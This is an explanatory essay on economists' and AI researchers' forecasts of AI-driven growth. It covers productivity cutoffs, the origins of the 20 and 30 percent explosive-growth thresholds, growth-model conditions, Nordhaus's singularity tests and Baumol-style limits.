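The most detailed evidence on what experts expect comes from a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, analyzed answers from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took about eight hours on average. Participants forecast the American economy for 2025–29 and 2045–49, first according to their own views and then on the assumption that AI would reach one of three levels of capability by the end of 2030:

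- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people in most mental and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

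The researchers counted a capability only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do. They reminded participants that businesses might take much longer to start using it. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent.

The median forecasts for annual GDP growth were:

| Group | 2025–29, own view | 2045–49, own view | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, rapid progress | Range for 2045–49, rapid progress |
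|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The last column shows the range that the typical participant thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the true figure. It is so wide that the typical economist considered 1 percent growth about as plausible as 7 percent under rapid AI progress.

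Economists themselves forecast 2.5 percent growth, which is higher than most official and private projections for the same years, at close to 2 percent. Their most common reason for not going higher was that electricity and personal computers took decades to spread. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, several also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has. The 20 percent of participants with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh all other factors.

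Karger and colleagues describe the economists' forecasts under rapid progress as large changes that still have historical parallels. That is correct for GDP, which grew 4.06 percent a year in the United States from 1951 to 1973, but not for labor productivity. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected productivity growth of 3.2 percent a year by 2030 and 4.0 percent by 2050, while the AI experts' median for 2050 was 5.0 percent. Both 2050 figures are well above the 3.3 percent a year of 1948–73, the fastest long stretch on record. The economists could forecast record productivity growth alongside GDP growth that has historical precedent because they also expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62.6 percent to 55 percent.

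Cunningham had concluded from published forecasts that experts mostly disagree about how capable AI will become, and much less about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in their survey's forecasts. For economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2025–29, more than 80 percent of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how much growth a given level of AI would bring accounted for 16.1 percent, and disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for only 0.3 percent.

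Part of that contrast may come from the survey's design. Two people asked to assume "rapid progress" could picture quite different AI systems, and their disagreement would then look like a dispute about economics. The researchers also concede that displaying past growth rates prominently may have pulled answers toward those rates. Only about 3 percent of the experts they invited finished the questionnaire. But these problems could not easily reverse a gap as wide as the one between 16.1 and 0.3. If that gap is even roughly right, economists could still disagree about growth after AI had reached every milestone on the list, until the growth figures came in.

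### Cutoffs that people have already named

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford has bet Robert Gordon $400 that labor productivity in private nonfarm business will grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon's work on the slowdown after 1970 supplied one of the low baselines for American growth. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, an essay by a business partner of Brynjolfsson's, quotes the terms and attributes Gordon's doubt to average growth of only 1.1 percent in the 2010s. In *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that it was "more of a reputational bet", and Gordon said that AI would raise productivity, but not as electricity and computers did. Fourteen forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put Brynjolfsson's chance of winning at 66 percent,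 on the page *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*.

Growth has averaged about 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, so Brynjolfsson will win his bet even if it averages only about 1 percent for the rest of the decade, which would be a poor result. The cutoff suited a dispute over whether the slump of the 2010s would end, but it is below the postwar average, so it can't distinguish an ordinary boom from an extraordinary one.

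Investors appear to be counting on much faster growth. In *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data*, the economist Dean Baker argues that American stock prices make sense only if productivity grows 4 to 5 percent a year, since otherwise profits can't rise enough to give shareholders their usual return. At 4 percent, output per hour doubles in about 18 years. Baker takes this as a reason to think stocks are overpriced, not as a forecast. The figure assumes that profits don't take a larger share of income from wages, and American companies earn part of their profits abroad. Still, it gives a rough idea of how far investors' hopes exceed most economists' forecasts.

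The highest figures in this range are the 5 to 10 extra percentage points of annual productivity growth that Syverson attributes to some AI enthusiasts. Added to a baseline of 1.5 percent, they would bring growth to 6.5 to 11.5 percent a year. Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, warns that even a few years at that pace might displace workers faster than they could find other jobs.

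### Why a GDP cutoff has to move with hours worked

Productivity cutoffs don't carry over directly to GDP. Suppose GDP grows 4 percent a year. If hours worked grow 1.7 percent, as they did in American business in the 1990s, output per hour grows only 2.3 percent, which is ordinary. If hours grow 0.3 percent, in line with CBO's forecast for population, output per hour grows 3.7 percent, faster than in the postwar boom. Karger and colleagues similarly say of their own results that, because the population now grows more slowly, GDP growth of around 4 percent would mean faster growth per person than the country had in 1951–73.

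A workable rule for GDP growth starts from CBO's projection of 1.8 percent. Each point of productivity growth above the 1.5 percent baseline adds about three-quarters of a point, because the nonfarm business sector makes up about that share of GDP. Each point by which growth in business hours falls short of CBO's forecast subtracts about as much. The rule assumes that CBO's projection includes roughly baseline productivity growth, which is accurate enough for a cutoff.

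The rule is also useful for judging optimistic official forecasts. The Trump administration expects GDP to grow 3.0 percent a year, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. If hours worked grow as CBO forecasts, reaching that rate would take about 1.6 extra percentage points of productivity growth. That is slightly more than the largest ordinary boom added, and about sixteen times what CBO expects AI to add.

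### A scale of cutoffs

The following scale applies to labor productivity in nonfarm business. The GDP column assumes that hours grow as CBO expects:

| Labor productivity growth per year | Sustained for | Equivalent GDP growth | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | 10 years | Below 2.6% | A weak boom or none |
| 2.5–3% | 10 years | 2.6–2.9% | An ordinary boom, similar to 1995–2004 |
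| 3–3.5% | 10 years | 2.9–3.3% | As fast as the best postwar decades |
| Above 3.5% | 10 years | Above 3.3% | Too fast for an ordinary boom |
| Above 5% | 5 years | Above 4.5% | Beyond most forecasts for rapid AI progress |
| 6.5–11.5% | 3 years | 5.6–9.4% | The enthusiasts' forecast |

Productivity growth of about 3.5 percent a year for a decade would therefore be too fast for an ordinary technology boom. It would exceed growth in the postwar boom, which had several great inventions behind it, and would be 2 percentage points above the baseline, whereas no single technology has clearly added more than 1.5. Shorter periods need a higher cutoff. Baker's five-year averages of productivity growth rose above 3.5 percent at the peak of the internet boom, so 4 percent is safer over five years. For the growth rates at the bottom of the table, three years may be enough, because a rebound from a recession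 can produce one year of very fast growth but is unlikely to produce three.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is closer than labor productivity to what people mean by technological progress, but it makes a poor cutoff because estimates of its record growth rate range from 2.2 to almost 3.5 percent a year. It is more useful as a check on labor productivity. If labor productivity grew 4 percent a year while utilization-adjusted TFP grew only 1 percent, that would suggest an investment boom that might not last.

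A fair objection is that any such line is arbitrary. Nothing in the economy changes at exactly 3.5 percent, and an economy growing at 3.6 percent hardly differs from one growing at 3.4 percent. The line is based on a few booms in one or two countries, and a technology could beat that record by a few tenths of a point while resembling electricity in every other respect. The line would also be higher if the baseline were 2.2 percent instead of 1.5 percent.

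The choice of line matters less than it seems, because few forecasts lie close to it. On a baseline of 1.5 percent, the OECD's highest estimate implies growth of 2.8 percent, and that of Goldman Sachs implies 3.0. Economists forecast 3.2 percent for 2030 under rapid progress. All three are below the line whether it is drawn at 3.5 or 4 percent. The rate that Baker says share prices require, the AI experts' forecast of 5.0 percent for 2050 and the enthusiasts' figures are at or above it in both cases. Only the economists' forecast for 2050 under rapid progress, at exactly 4.0 percent, depends much on where the line is drawn. The choice matters even less for growth of 20 or 30 percent.

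A result near the line also doesn't have to settle the dispute completely. In economists' pooled forecasts for 2025–29, GDP growth above about 4.6 percent has a 10 percent chance overall and a little over 25 percent if AI progress is rapid. Growth that fast would be strong evidence of rapid progress but not proof, raising its probability from the economists' 14 percent to a bit more than a third.

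A cutoff is valuable because people fix it before they know the result. Without one, both sides could claim that growth of 3.2 percent in the early 2030s supported their view. Those who expected a normal technology could compare it with 1995–2004, while those who expected a transformation could point out that growth had doubled. Brynjolfsson and Gordon prevented this by specifying the sector, the growth rate, and the first and last quarters. A bet on whether AI is an ordinary technology could use the same terms, with a rate of 3.5 percent instead of 1.8 percent.

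## Where do the 20 and 30 percent thresholds for explosive growth come from?

Most of the researchers who proposed thresholds for explosive growth set them at about ten times today's growth rate. World output grows about 3 percent a year and output per person in the richest economies about 2 percent, so ten times today's rate is 30 percent by the first measure and 20 percent by the second. The researchers had in mind a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, and they didn't base the thresholds on the record of past technology booms.

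### The definitions and their purposes

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra defined "transformative AI" as AI that makes gross world product (GWP), the total output of all countries, grow by about 20 to 30 percent a year. Cotra needed the definition for a forecast at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know how far off powerful AI was before deciding how to divide its money among causes. Cotra estimated the chance of transformative AI at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100.

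Those are high probabilities for something that has never happened, and Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson investigated whether economics gave good reason to dismiss them. His 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, replaced the range with a single figure, defining growth as explosive when GWP rises by more than 30 percent in a year.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu kept the 30 percent threshold but measured it from the highest GWP in any earlier year, so growth is explosive only if GWP exceeds 130 percent of that peak. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and output recovered to 95 the next year, it would have grown by 36 percent but still be below its level before the disaster. Their definition excludes rebounds like this. It also uses output as measured by statistical agencies, so gains the agencies miss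 don't count.

Nordhaus chose 20 percent for a more practical reason. He wanted to estimate how many years remained before a "singularity", his term for the point where growth takes off because of information technology, so he needed a way to date it. He picked the year in which economic growth crosses 20 percent.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used doubling times rather than a fixed growth rate. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The test is meant to separate a future in which people see the change coming from one in which they don't, and it doesn't estimate how likely either is. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff involves growth close to Nordhaus's threshold.

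### How far the numbers are a convention

Davidson gives a historical reason for choosing 30 percent, though there is no theoretical reason to expect an economy to start working differently at 20 or 30 percent. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 percent a year to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred years to rise from 0.3 to 3. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30 percent, and simple curves fitted to the long record reach that rate within a few decades. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted one such curve to data going back to 10,000 BCE, and it implies that world output will become infinite by 2047.

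Output can't become infinite, so the curve has to fail at some point, and the figures for early history are uncertain enough that economists still argue about how smoothly growth sped up. The steady growth of the last 150 years is also evidence against continued acceleration. Davidson puts some weight on both patterns, with more on the recent one for forecasts of the near future. The long record is a fair argument against treating 2 or 3 percent growth as a law of nature, but it is a poor guide to when growth might speed up.

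The exact threshold matters less if growth is accelerating, because growth then doesn't stay between 20 and 30 percent for long. In the late stage of Nordhaus's model, for example, it takes about seven years to rise from 20 to 30 percent.

The choice between measuring national and world output matters more. All of these definitions except Nordhaus's refer to the whole world, whereas most of the evidence on AI and growth is American. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If its economy grew 30 percent in a year while every other country grew 3 percent, world output would grow by only about 10 percent. The United States could therefore be growing explosively well before the world met Davidson's definition.

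### Why AI could make growth accelerate

If a country doubles its workers, buildings and machines, it can build a copy of every factory and office it has, so its output should roughly double. Economists call this constant returns to scale. The new factories can use the same designs as the old ones, because ideas don't have to be invented again each time they are used. If the country also comes up with better designs, its output more than doubles, which is called increasing returns to scale.

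Increasing returns can make growth accelerate, but only if every input grows when output does. Davidson argues that this was true for most of history. More output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1880, families in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output stopped producing extra workers. Extra output still went into machines, but each additional machine adds less when there are no new workers to run it. Growth therefore stopped accelerating and settled at a roughly constant rate.

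AI could close the loop again:

1. The economy invests part of its output in computers, robots and AI systems.
2. These do work that only people could do before, so the effective workforce grows with investment instead of with the population.
3. Because labor and equipment now grow together, extra equipment no longer loses its value for lack of workers.
4. Some of the AI systems do research, which raises TFP.
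5. Output grows by a larger percentage than the inputs did, and the next round of investment is larger in proportion.

Whether the fifth step holds depends on two numbers. Let *b* be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of capital, including AI systems, rises by 1 percent and technology stays the same. Let *r* be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if:

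*b + r > 1*

This is Erdil and Besiroglu's condition in simpler notation. They set *r* to 0.32, an estimate for the American economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so doubling research effort doesn't double progress.

Capital earns about 40 percent of income today, so *b* is about 0.4 and the sum is 0.72. Doubling capital and research with the same workforce would raise output by only about 65 percent, and growth would gradually fade without more workers. If AI could do all the work that people do, *b* would be close to 1 and the sum close to 1.32, so the same doubling would raise output by about 150 percent. Since *r* is 0.32, the sum exceeds 1 as long as *b* exceeds 0.68, so the argument holds even if a copy of a factory adds somewhat less output than the original.

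The argument's weak point is that *b* can rise that far only if AI replaces people in almost everything, because tasks that it can't do may hold back the rest. Some economists also attribute growth mainly to institutions such as property rights. If they are right, adding workers, human or artificial, would raise growth less than the formula implies. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this lowers confidence in the argument but still consider it strong.

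Constant growth is almost as hard to explain. Most models produce steady 2 percent growth forever only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and the slightest change sends growth toward zero or infinity. Davidson gives about 75 percent weight to a different account, in which growth was steady because the number of researchers rose fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. That account implies that growth will slow as population growth does, unless AI takes over the research. Davidson therefore considers both stagnation and explosion plausible, and is less convinced by forecasts of 2 percent growth until 2100.

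### How growth could reach 30 percent

The condition shows whether growth would accelerate, but not how soon it would reach 30 percent. For that, Erdil and Besiroglu use a second model, in which technology doesn't improve at all. AI systems in this model do the work of people, and the economy grows simply by building more of them. Growth settles above 30 percent a year if:

*cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)*

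An AI system that does one person's work would cost about $15,000, based on a best guess of the human brain's computing speed, 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the price of AI hardware at the time. At that price, the saving rate, which is the share of output that an economy invests, would have to be only 20 percent, which is normal for a rich country.

The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. At $30,000 each, the economy would have to invest about a third of its output, as some East Asian countries have done. At $150,000, it would have to invest all of its output. Estimates of the brain's computing speed could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The $15,000 figure also assumes software as efficient as the brain, and it covers computing but not the body that a roofer or a nurse needs. On the other hand, the model holds the price of hardware constant, though it has been falling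 for decades. The calculation makes 30 percent growth conceivable without any new inventions after the AI itself, but it can't show that 30 percent is more likely than 10.

### Automating production and automating research

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025) reviews the theory and treats the automation of production separately from the automation of research. The two have quite different effects on growth.

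If machines can do all the work of production, including building more machines, growth speeds up in almost every standard model. Suppose each machine produces goods worth as much as itself every year, and the economy invests 30 percent of that output in new machines. The stock of machines then grows 30 percent a year, minus the share that wears out, and output grows at the same rate, even without new inventions. If the machines also improve, the growth rate keeps rising.

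Scarce natural resources would slow growth, but it could still reach 20 or 30 percent a year. Land, minerals and other resources earn less than 5 percent of income. If their share were a constant 5 percent, output growth would eventually settle at TFP growth divided by 0.05, according to Trammell and Korinek's formula. TFP growth of 1 percent a year, the American average for 2000–2014 in Nordhaus's figures, would then give output growth of 20 percent, and TFP growth of 1.5 percent would give 30 percent. A resource share of 10 percent would halve those rates.

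Automating research alone has a less certain effect. People still do the work of production, so extra output can come only from better technology, and growth accelerates only if *r* by itself exceeds 1. With *r* at about a third, it wouldn't. Growth would surge while the computing power used for research rose quickly, then settle at a rate about 50 percent higher than before, still limited by population growth. The surge could be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The total computing power of these chips has been doubling every ten months.

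The value of *r* also varies widely. One estimate is 0.6, on the grounds that human research teams grew partly by taking in less able people, whereas a laboratory can run any number of copies of its best AI model. In semiconductors, the number of researchers has grown only a fifth as fast as chip efficiency, which implies an *r* of about 5 if the industry's progress didn't depend on advances elsewhere. For AI software, *r* appears to be above 1. Acceleration therefore looks possible within computing even if it doesn't in the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek point out that research may also need information that only real economic activity generates, in which case even a million brilliant AI researchers would eventually run short of data.

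When AI automates both, Trammell and Korinek derive the same condition as Erdil and Besiroglu, *b + r > 1*. Full automation of production raises *b* to about 1, so any positive *r* is enough to meet the condition.

### Feedback between fields of research

Research in one field often helps others. For example, better software can design better chips, which run more copies of the software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modeled these links, with progress in each sector making research in other sectors more productive. According to their *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Anthropic and OpenAI have said openly that they plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

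Their model has two feedback loops. The technological loop runs from one field of research to another and back, as with software and chips. The economic loop runs through income: better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more research. Working against both are diminishing returns, as ideas in every field get harder to find. Growth becomes explosive if:

*strength of the technological loop + strength of the economic loop > drag from diminishing returns*

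This is a broader version of the condition for a single sector. A sector that couldn't sustain acceleration alone may do so with help from related sectors, so a small amount of automation in many sectors can have a large effect.

Davidson and colleagues then ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI fully automates software research and does 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years.

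The six years in that result begin when AI has fully automated software research, so the simulation gives no date for a singularity, the point where output in the equations becomes infinite. A real economy would run into some limit that the equations omit before that point, though its growth might pass 30 percent on the way. In the 2026 paper, unlike in Davidson's 2021 report, "explosive" describes growth that keeps accelerating, however slow it is at first. An economy whose growth rises from 2.0 to 2.1 to 2.2 percent could qualify.

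The six-year figure also depends on how quickly returns to software research diminish, which economists have observed for only a few years and only while people did most of the work. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Critics of explosive growth doubt that it will, so this part of the finding mainly clarifies what the two sides disagree about.

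### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus's model has no research loop. Technology improves at a fixed rate, and growth accelerates only because information capital, meaning computers, software and similar assets, takes over from labor. What decides the outcome is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another:

- **Below 1.** Labor remains the scarce input. Capital's share of income shrinks toward zero, and better computers eventually stop mattering for growth.
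- **Exactly 1.** Shares of income stay constant, and so does growth.
- **Above 1.** Capital's share rises toward 100 percent. Because capital can produce more capital, growth rises without limit.

In a simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25, kept the number of workers constant and let capital become 10 percent more effective each year. Growth does not change dramatically for decades, but it becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Workers receive only a tiny share of output, but output is so enormous that wages rise too, by 200 percent a year in year 80.

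The wait is long because the simulation uses an elasticity of 1.25. At that value, effective capital per worker must grow almost 8,000-fold before capital's share of income rises from 40 to 80 percent. With an elasticity of 2, a 36-fold increase would be enough. No one knows the elasticity between people and future AI systems, so the 70 years should not be taken as a forecast. The simulation does show that growth in a model can look ordinary for a long time before it becomes explosive.

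Elastic demand isn't enough to produce a singularity. If consumers spent more and more of their income on the products that improve fastest, growth would rise toward the rate of improvement in those products and stop there. Nordhaus found that American consumers had shifted their spending slightly in the opposite direction since 1929, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

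### The tests and their results

Nordhaus turned the model into six tests. In the version published in 2021, he described them as a source of early warning signs and concluded that the singularity is not near. The detailed results in the table below are from his January 2017 draft, which used data up to about 2015. The last column shows ratings as of July 2026 from *Tracking the economic singularity*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that updates three of the tests and adds its own indicators.

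| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | When the trend would reach the mark | Stanford rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | Ambiguous | No date | Not tracked |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative | No date | Neutral |
| Rising share of income for capital | Positive | About 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | No date | Not tracked |
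| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive | More than 100 years | Mild to strong evidence |
| Unmeasured gains showing up outside information technology | Negative | No date | Not tracked |

Productivity growth is the simplest test, and in the 2000s and early 2010s it was too slow to pass. Labor productivity has grown somewhat faster since then, but still at an ordinary rate. In its July 2026 update, the Stanford lab saw no break from recent growth rates in either labor productivity or TFP.

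**Capital's share of income** had risen by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent at about the time the share passes 80 percent. From that trend, Nordhaus calculated that the American share would reach 80 percent in 2100, give or take 20 years. That implies a share of about 40 percent in 2015, and about 45 percent in 2026 if the trend has continued. The Stanford lab reports that the share is still rising, with no sign that the trend is weakening. Nordhaus cautioned that no one fully understood the rise, and that some of it might come from housing or measurement errors.

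**Capital relative to output.** Nordhaus expected capital, adjusted for improvements in quality, to grow faster than output by a widening margin, but the ratio of capital to output had drifted down since 1960. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion, which is about 2.4 times US GDP in 2024. The Stanford lab dropped this test because the ratio could move either way. It might rise if firms accumulated AI equipment before that equipment raised output much, but it would fall in an economy of self-reproducing machines, where each unit of capital would produce more and more.

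Arithmetic supports the lab's decision. For capital to grow 30 percent a year at today's ratio of capital to output, the country would have to devote more than 70 percent of its output to adding capital. If it devoted 20 percent, capital could grow that fast only if the stock were worth no more than about two-thirds of a year's output. Explosive growth therefore almost requires the ratio to fall far below its present level, at least when capital is counted without adjusting for quality.

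**Information capital.** In Nordhaus's data, software and other intellectual property made up a growing share of the capital stock, while the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen. Equipment's share has since recovered to its level in the early 2000s, according to the Stanford lab, and the share of software and research has kept rising. But Americans still spent only about $0.5 trillion on information processing equipment in 2024, less than 2 percent of GDP.

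The two positive tests and the projected dates are weaker evidence than they look. Nordhaus called his projections primitive. They extend past trends in a straight line, but those trends would bend upward in an accelerating economy, so the dates will tend to be too late if the theory is correct and are meaningless if it is wrong.

The Stanford ratings call for similar caution. The lab rates two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and finds no decisive evidence. It compares each series with the range expected if the series had stayed near its 2010 level, and rates it as mild evidence at the 80th percentile and strong at the 95th. Two or three of the twelve should reach at least "mild" by chance. Six do, but three of those six measure information capital in different ways and so aren't independent. Because the comparison is with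 2010, an older trend can also count as evidence just by continuing. Both indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, were rising long before modern AI.

Trammell and Korinek report that bringing Nordhaus's analysis up to 2025 leaves his conclusions unchanged.

### Signs that could appear before fast growth

Capital's share of income should rise well before growth becomes very fast. With a constant workforce, output growth in Nordhaus's model equals capital's share multiplied by the growth of effective capital. If effective capital grows 25 percent a year, output grows 10 percent when capital's share is 40 percent, and 20 percent when it is 80 percent. An economy where capital's share is 45 percent is far from that level, but a jump of several points within a few years would be a serious warning. However, Trammell and Korinek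 show that growth could soar while labor kept a constant share if machines could build other machines but people were still needed to make consumer goods.

The Stanford lab has a more specific indicator for that case. It traces each dollar spent on a product down the supply chain and calculates the share that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making the product, and the machines that make it, without any human labor. In electronics, the industry where one would look first, the share is flat or falling slightly. This is probably the best evidence that the economy has not begun moving toward machines that build more machines without human labor.

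Interest rates could move first, because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. The Stanford lab's page listed real interest rates as neutral in an earlier version and as mild evidence in the July 2026 version. But rates also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as heavy government borrowing, and investors can be wrong. Electricity generation has grown slightly faster than usual, which is a more physical sign of the same build-up, but a data center uses just as much power if its owners have misjudged demand.

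All of these signs work best if AI automates production gradually. Trammell and Korinek warn that if AI automates research first, there may be very little warning in the economic data, because laboratories could make most of their progress before firms produced much with it. The absence of warning signs is therefore good evidence against an explosion already under way, but weaker evidence against one that starts in a research laboratory a few years from now.

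### How likely the authors think it is

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century. They caution against putting much confidence in that estimate because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

Davidson's estimate has two parts. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports that he gave human-level AI a more than 30 percent chance of arriving in time for explosive growth by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he put the chance of explosive growth at about 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrived. Multiplying the two gives roughly 10 percent. Most of the doubt in the first part was about AI rather than economics. Someone who now thinks such AI is 90 percent likely to arrive in time, and keeps the second part at 30 percent,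 would get 27 percent.

The economists in the most thorough long-range survey that Davidson could find were much more skeptical. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that growth in GDP per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100, and the shape of their forecasts implied a chance of explosive growth far below 1 percent. But the survey had no questions about explosive growth and didn't mention AI, and participants saw growth rates only for the twentieth century, when growth was steady.

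Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities. The 2026 paper's six-year result isn't a probability either, and it holds only if AI first automates software research. The existing probability estimates cover the whole period up to 2100, so someone who agrees with Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds could still expect growth of 2 or 3 percent for the next several decades.

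## Could AI transform the economy while GDP growth stays ordinary?

Productivity growth below the cutoff of 3.5 percent a year is harder to interpret than growth above it, because an industry can improve enormously and still add little to GDP. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of Tom Davidson's 2021 report, the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones reports that a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine in 2018. Agriculture once made up about half of GDP, but food became so cheap that agriculture's share is now only a couple of percent. Further advances in farming therefore hardly affect total GDP.

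### How a fast-growing sector loses weight

Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all sectors, weighted by what people spend on each:

*GDP growth ≈ (sector A's share of spending × growth in A's output) + (sector B's share × growth in B's output) + …*

In calculating GDP growth, statisticians weight each product by its share of spending, and they keep updating those shares. If a product's price collapses, people may spend less on it even while buying much more of it, and its weight falls.

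Suppose a sector that relies on AI starts with 10 percent of all spending. Its output grows 50 percent a year, while output in the rest of the economy grows 1.5 percent. If the sector's price falls by a third each year relative to total spending, people spend as much on it as before and its share stays at 10 percent. If the price falls by more than half each year, the share shrinks by a third annually. The table uses the share at the start of each year:

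| Year | GDP growth if the share stays at 10% | Share if it shrinks | GDP growth if the share shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

In both cases the sector produces almost 58 times as much after ten years as it did at the start. But when its share shrinks, GDP growth in the tenth year looks ordinary.

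GDP growth is still unusually fast in the early years. Even though the sector's share of spending shrinks, the economy is 22 percent larger after five years, compared with 8 percent if every sector had grown 1.5 percent a year. A falling share can keep GDP growth close to normal from the start only if the sector is small. If this one had begun with 1 percent of spending, GDP would have grown 2.0 percent in the first year.

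Charles Jones, a Stanford economist quoted by Conversable Economist, notes that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American growth stayed near 2 percent a year throughout. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that the share of American business income paid to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

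A product's share of spending doesn't always shrink when its price falls, however. In Nordhaus's data on consumer spending up to 2012, prices for a group of products that included telecommunications, video and internet services fell steadily, yet the group's share of spending rose in every period. Whether AI's share would shrink depends on how much more of its output people want as it gets cheaper, and we can't determine that from the history of computing.

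### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the general pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in factories, wages rise there, and theaters and schools have to pay more to keep their workers even if they produce no more than before, so ticket prices and school fees go up. If people keep buying plays and lessons anyway, slow-growing sectors take a rising share of spending, and growth in the whole economy drifts toward their rate.

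Cost disease has been mild so far. Nordhaus estimates that it has reduced consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. In *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022) found that changing sector shares reduced annual labor productivity growth by 0.16 points and annual TFP growth by 0.24 points between 1949 and 2019. The loss of TFP growth was largest in the 1980s, at almost half a point. Without these losses, TFP would have been 18 percent higher in 2019.

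Duernecker and colleagues expect a smaller loss in the future, because most of the past loss came from the shift from goods to services, and goods now make up only a fifth of the economy. They also find that consumers are fairly willing to switch toward the services that improve fastest.

A loss of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points is too small to hide explosive growth. But these estimates come from decades in which no large sector improved at close to 50 percent a year, so they can't tell us how large the loss would be if AI caused a large sector to improve that fast. In the two-sector example, the shrinking share lowers annual growth by almost 4 percentage points within five years.

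### Weak links

Newer models apply the same reasoning to tasks instead of sectors. A hospital that can read scans instantly still needs nurses to turn patients in bed. Economists call tasks complements when doing more of one can't make up for doing too little of another, and they call the task that limits total output a weak link. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two groups' growth forecasts largely to how seriously they take this constraint.

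Jones and Tonetti work out the limiting case, in which machines become infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes:

*output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

Here *s* is the automated tasks' share of GDP, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which must be below 1. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If *σ* is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so unlimited free software would make the economy 1 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.02 times as large, a gain of about 2 percent.

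Jones and Tonetti then suppose that machines become infinitely good at cognitive work worth a third of GDP. They prefer a *σ* of 0.3, which gives a gain of about 19 percent. (Their paper prints 18.)

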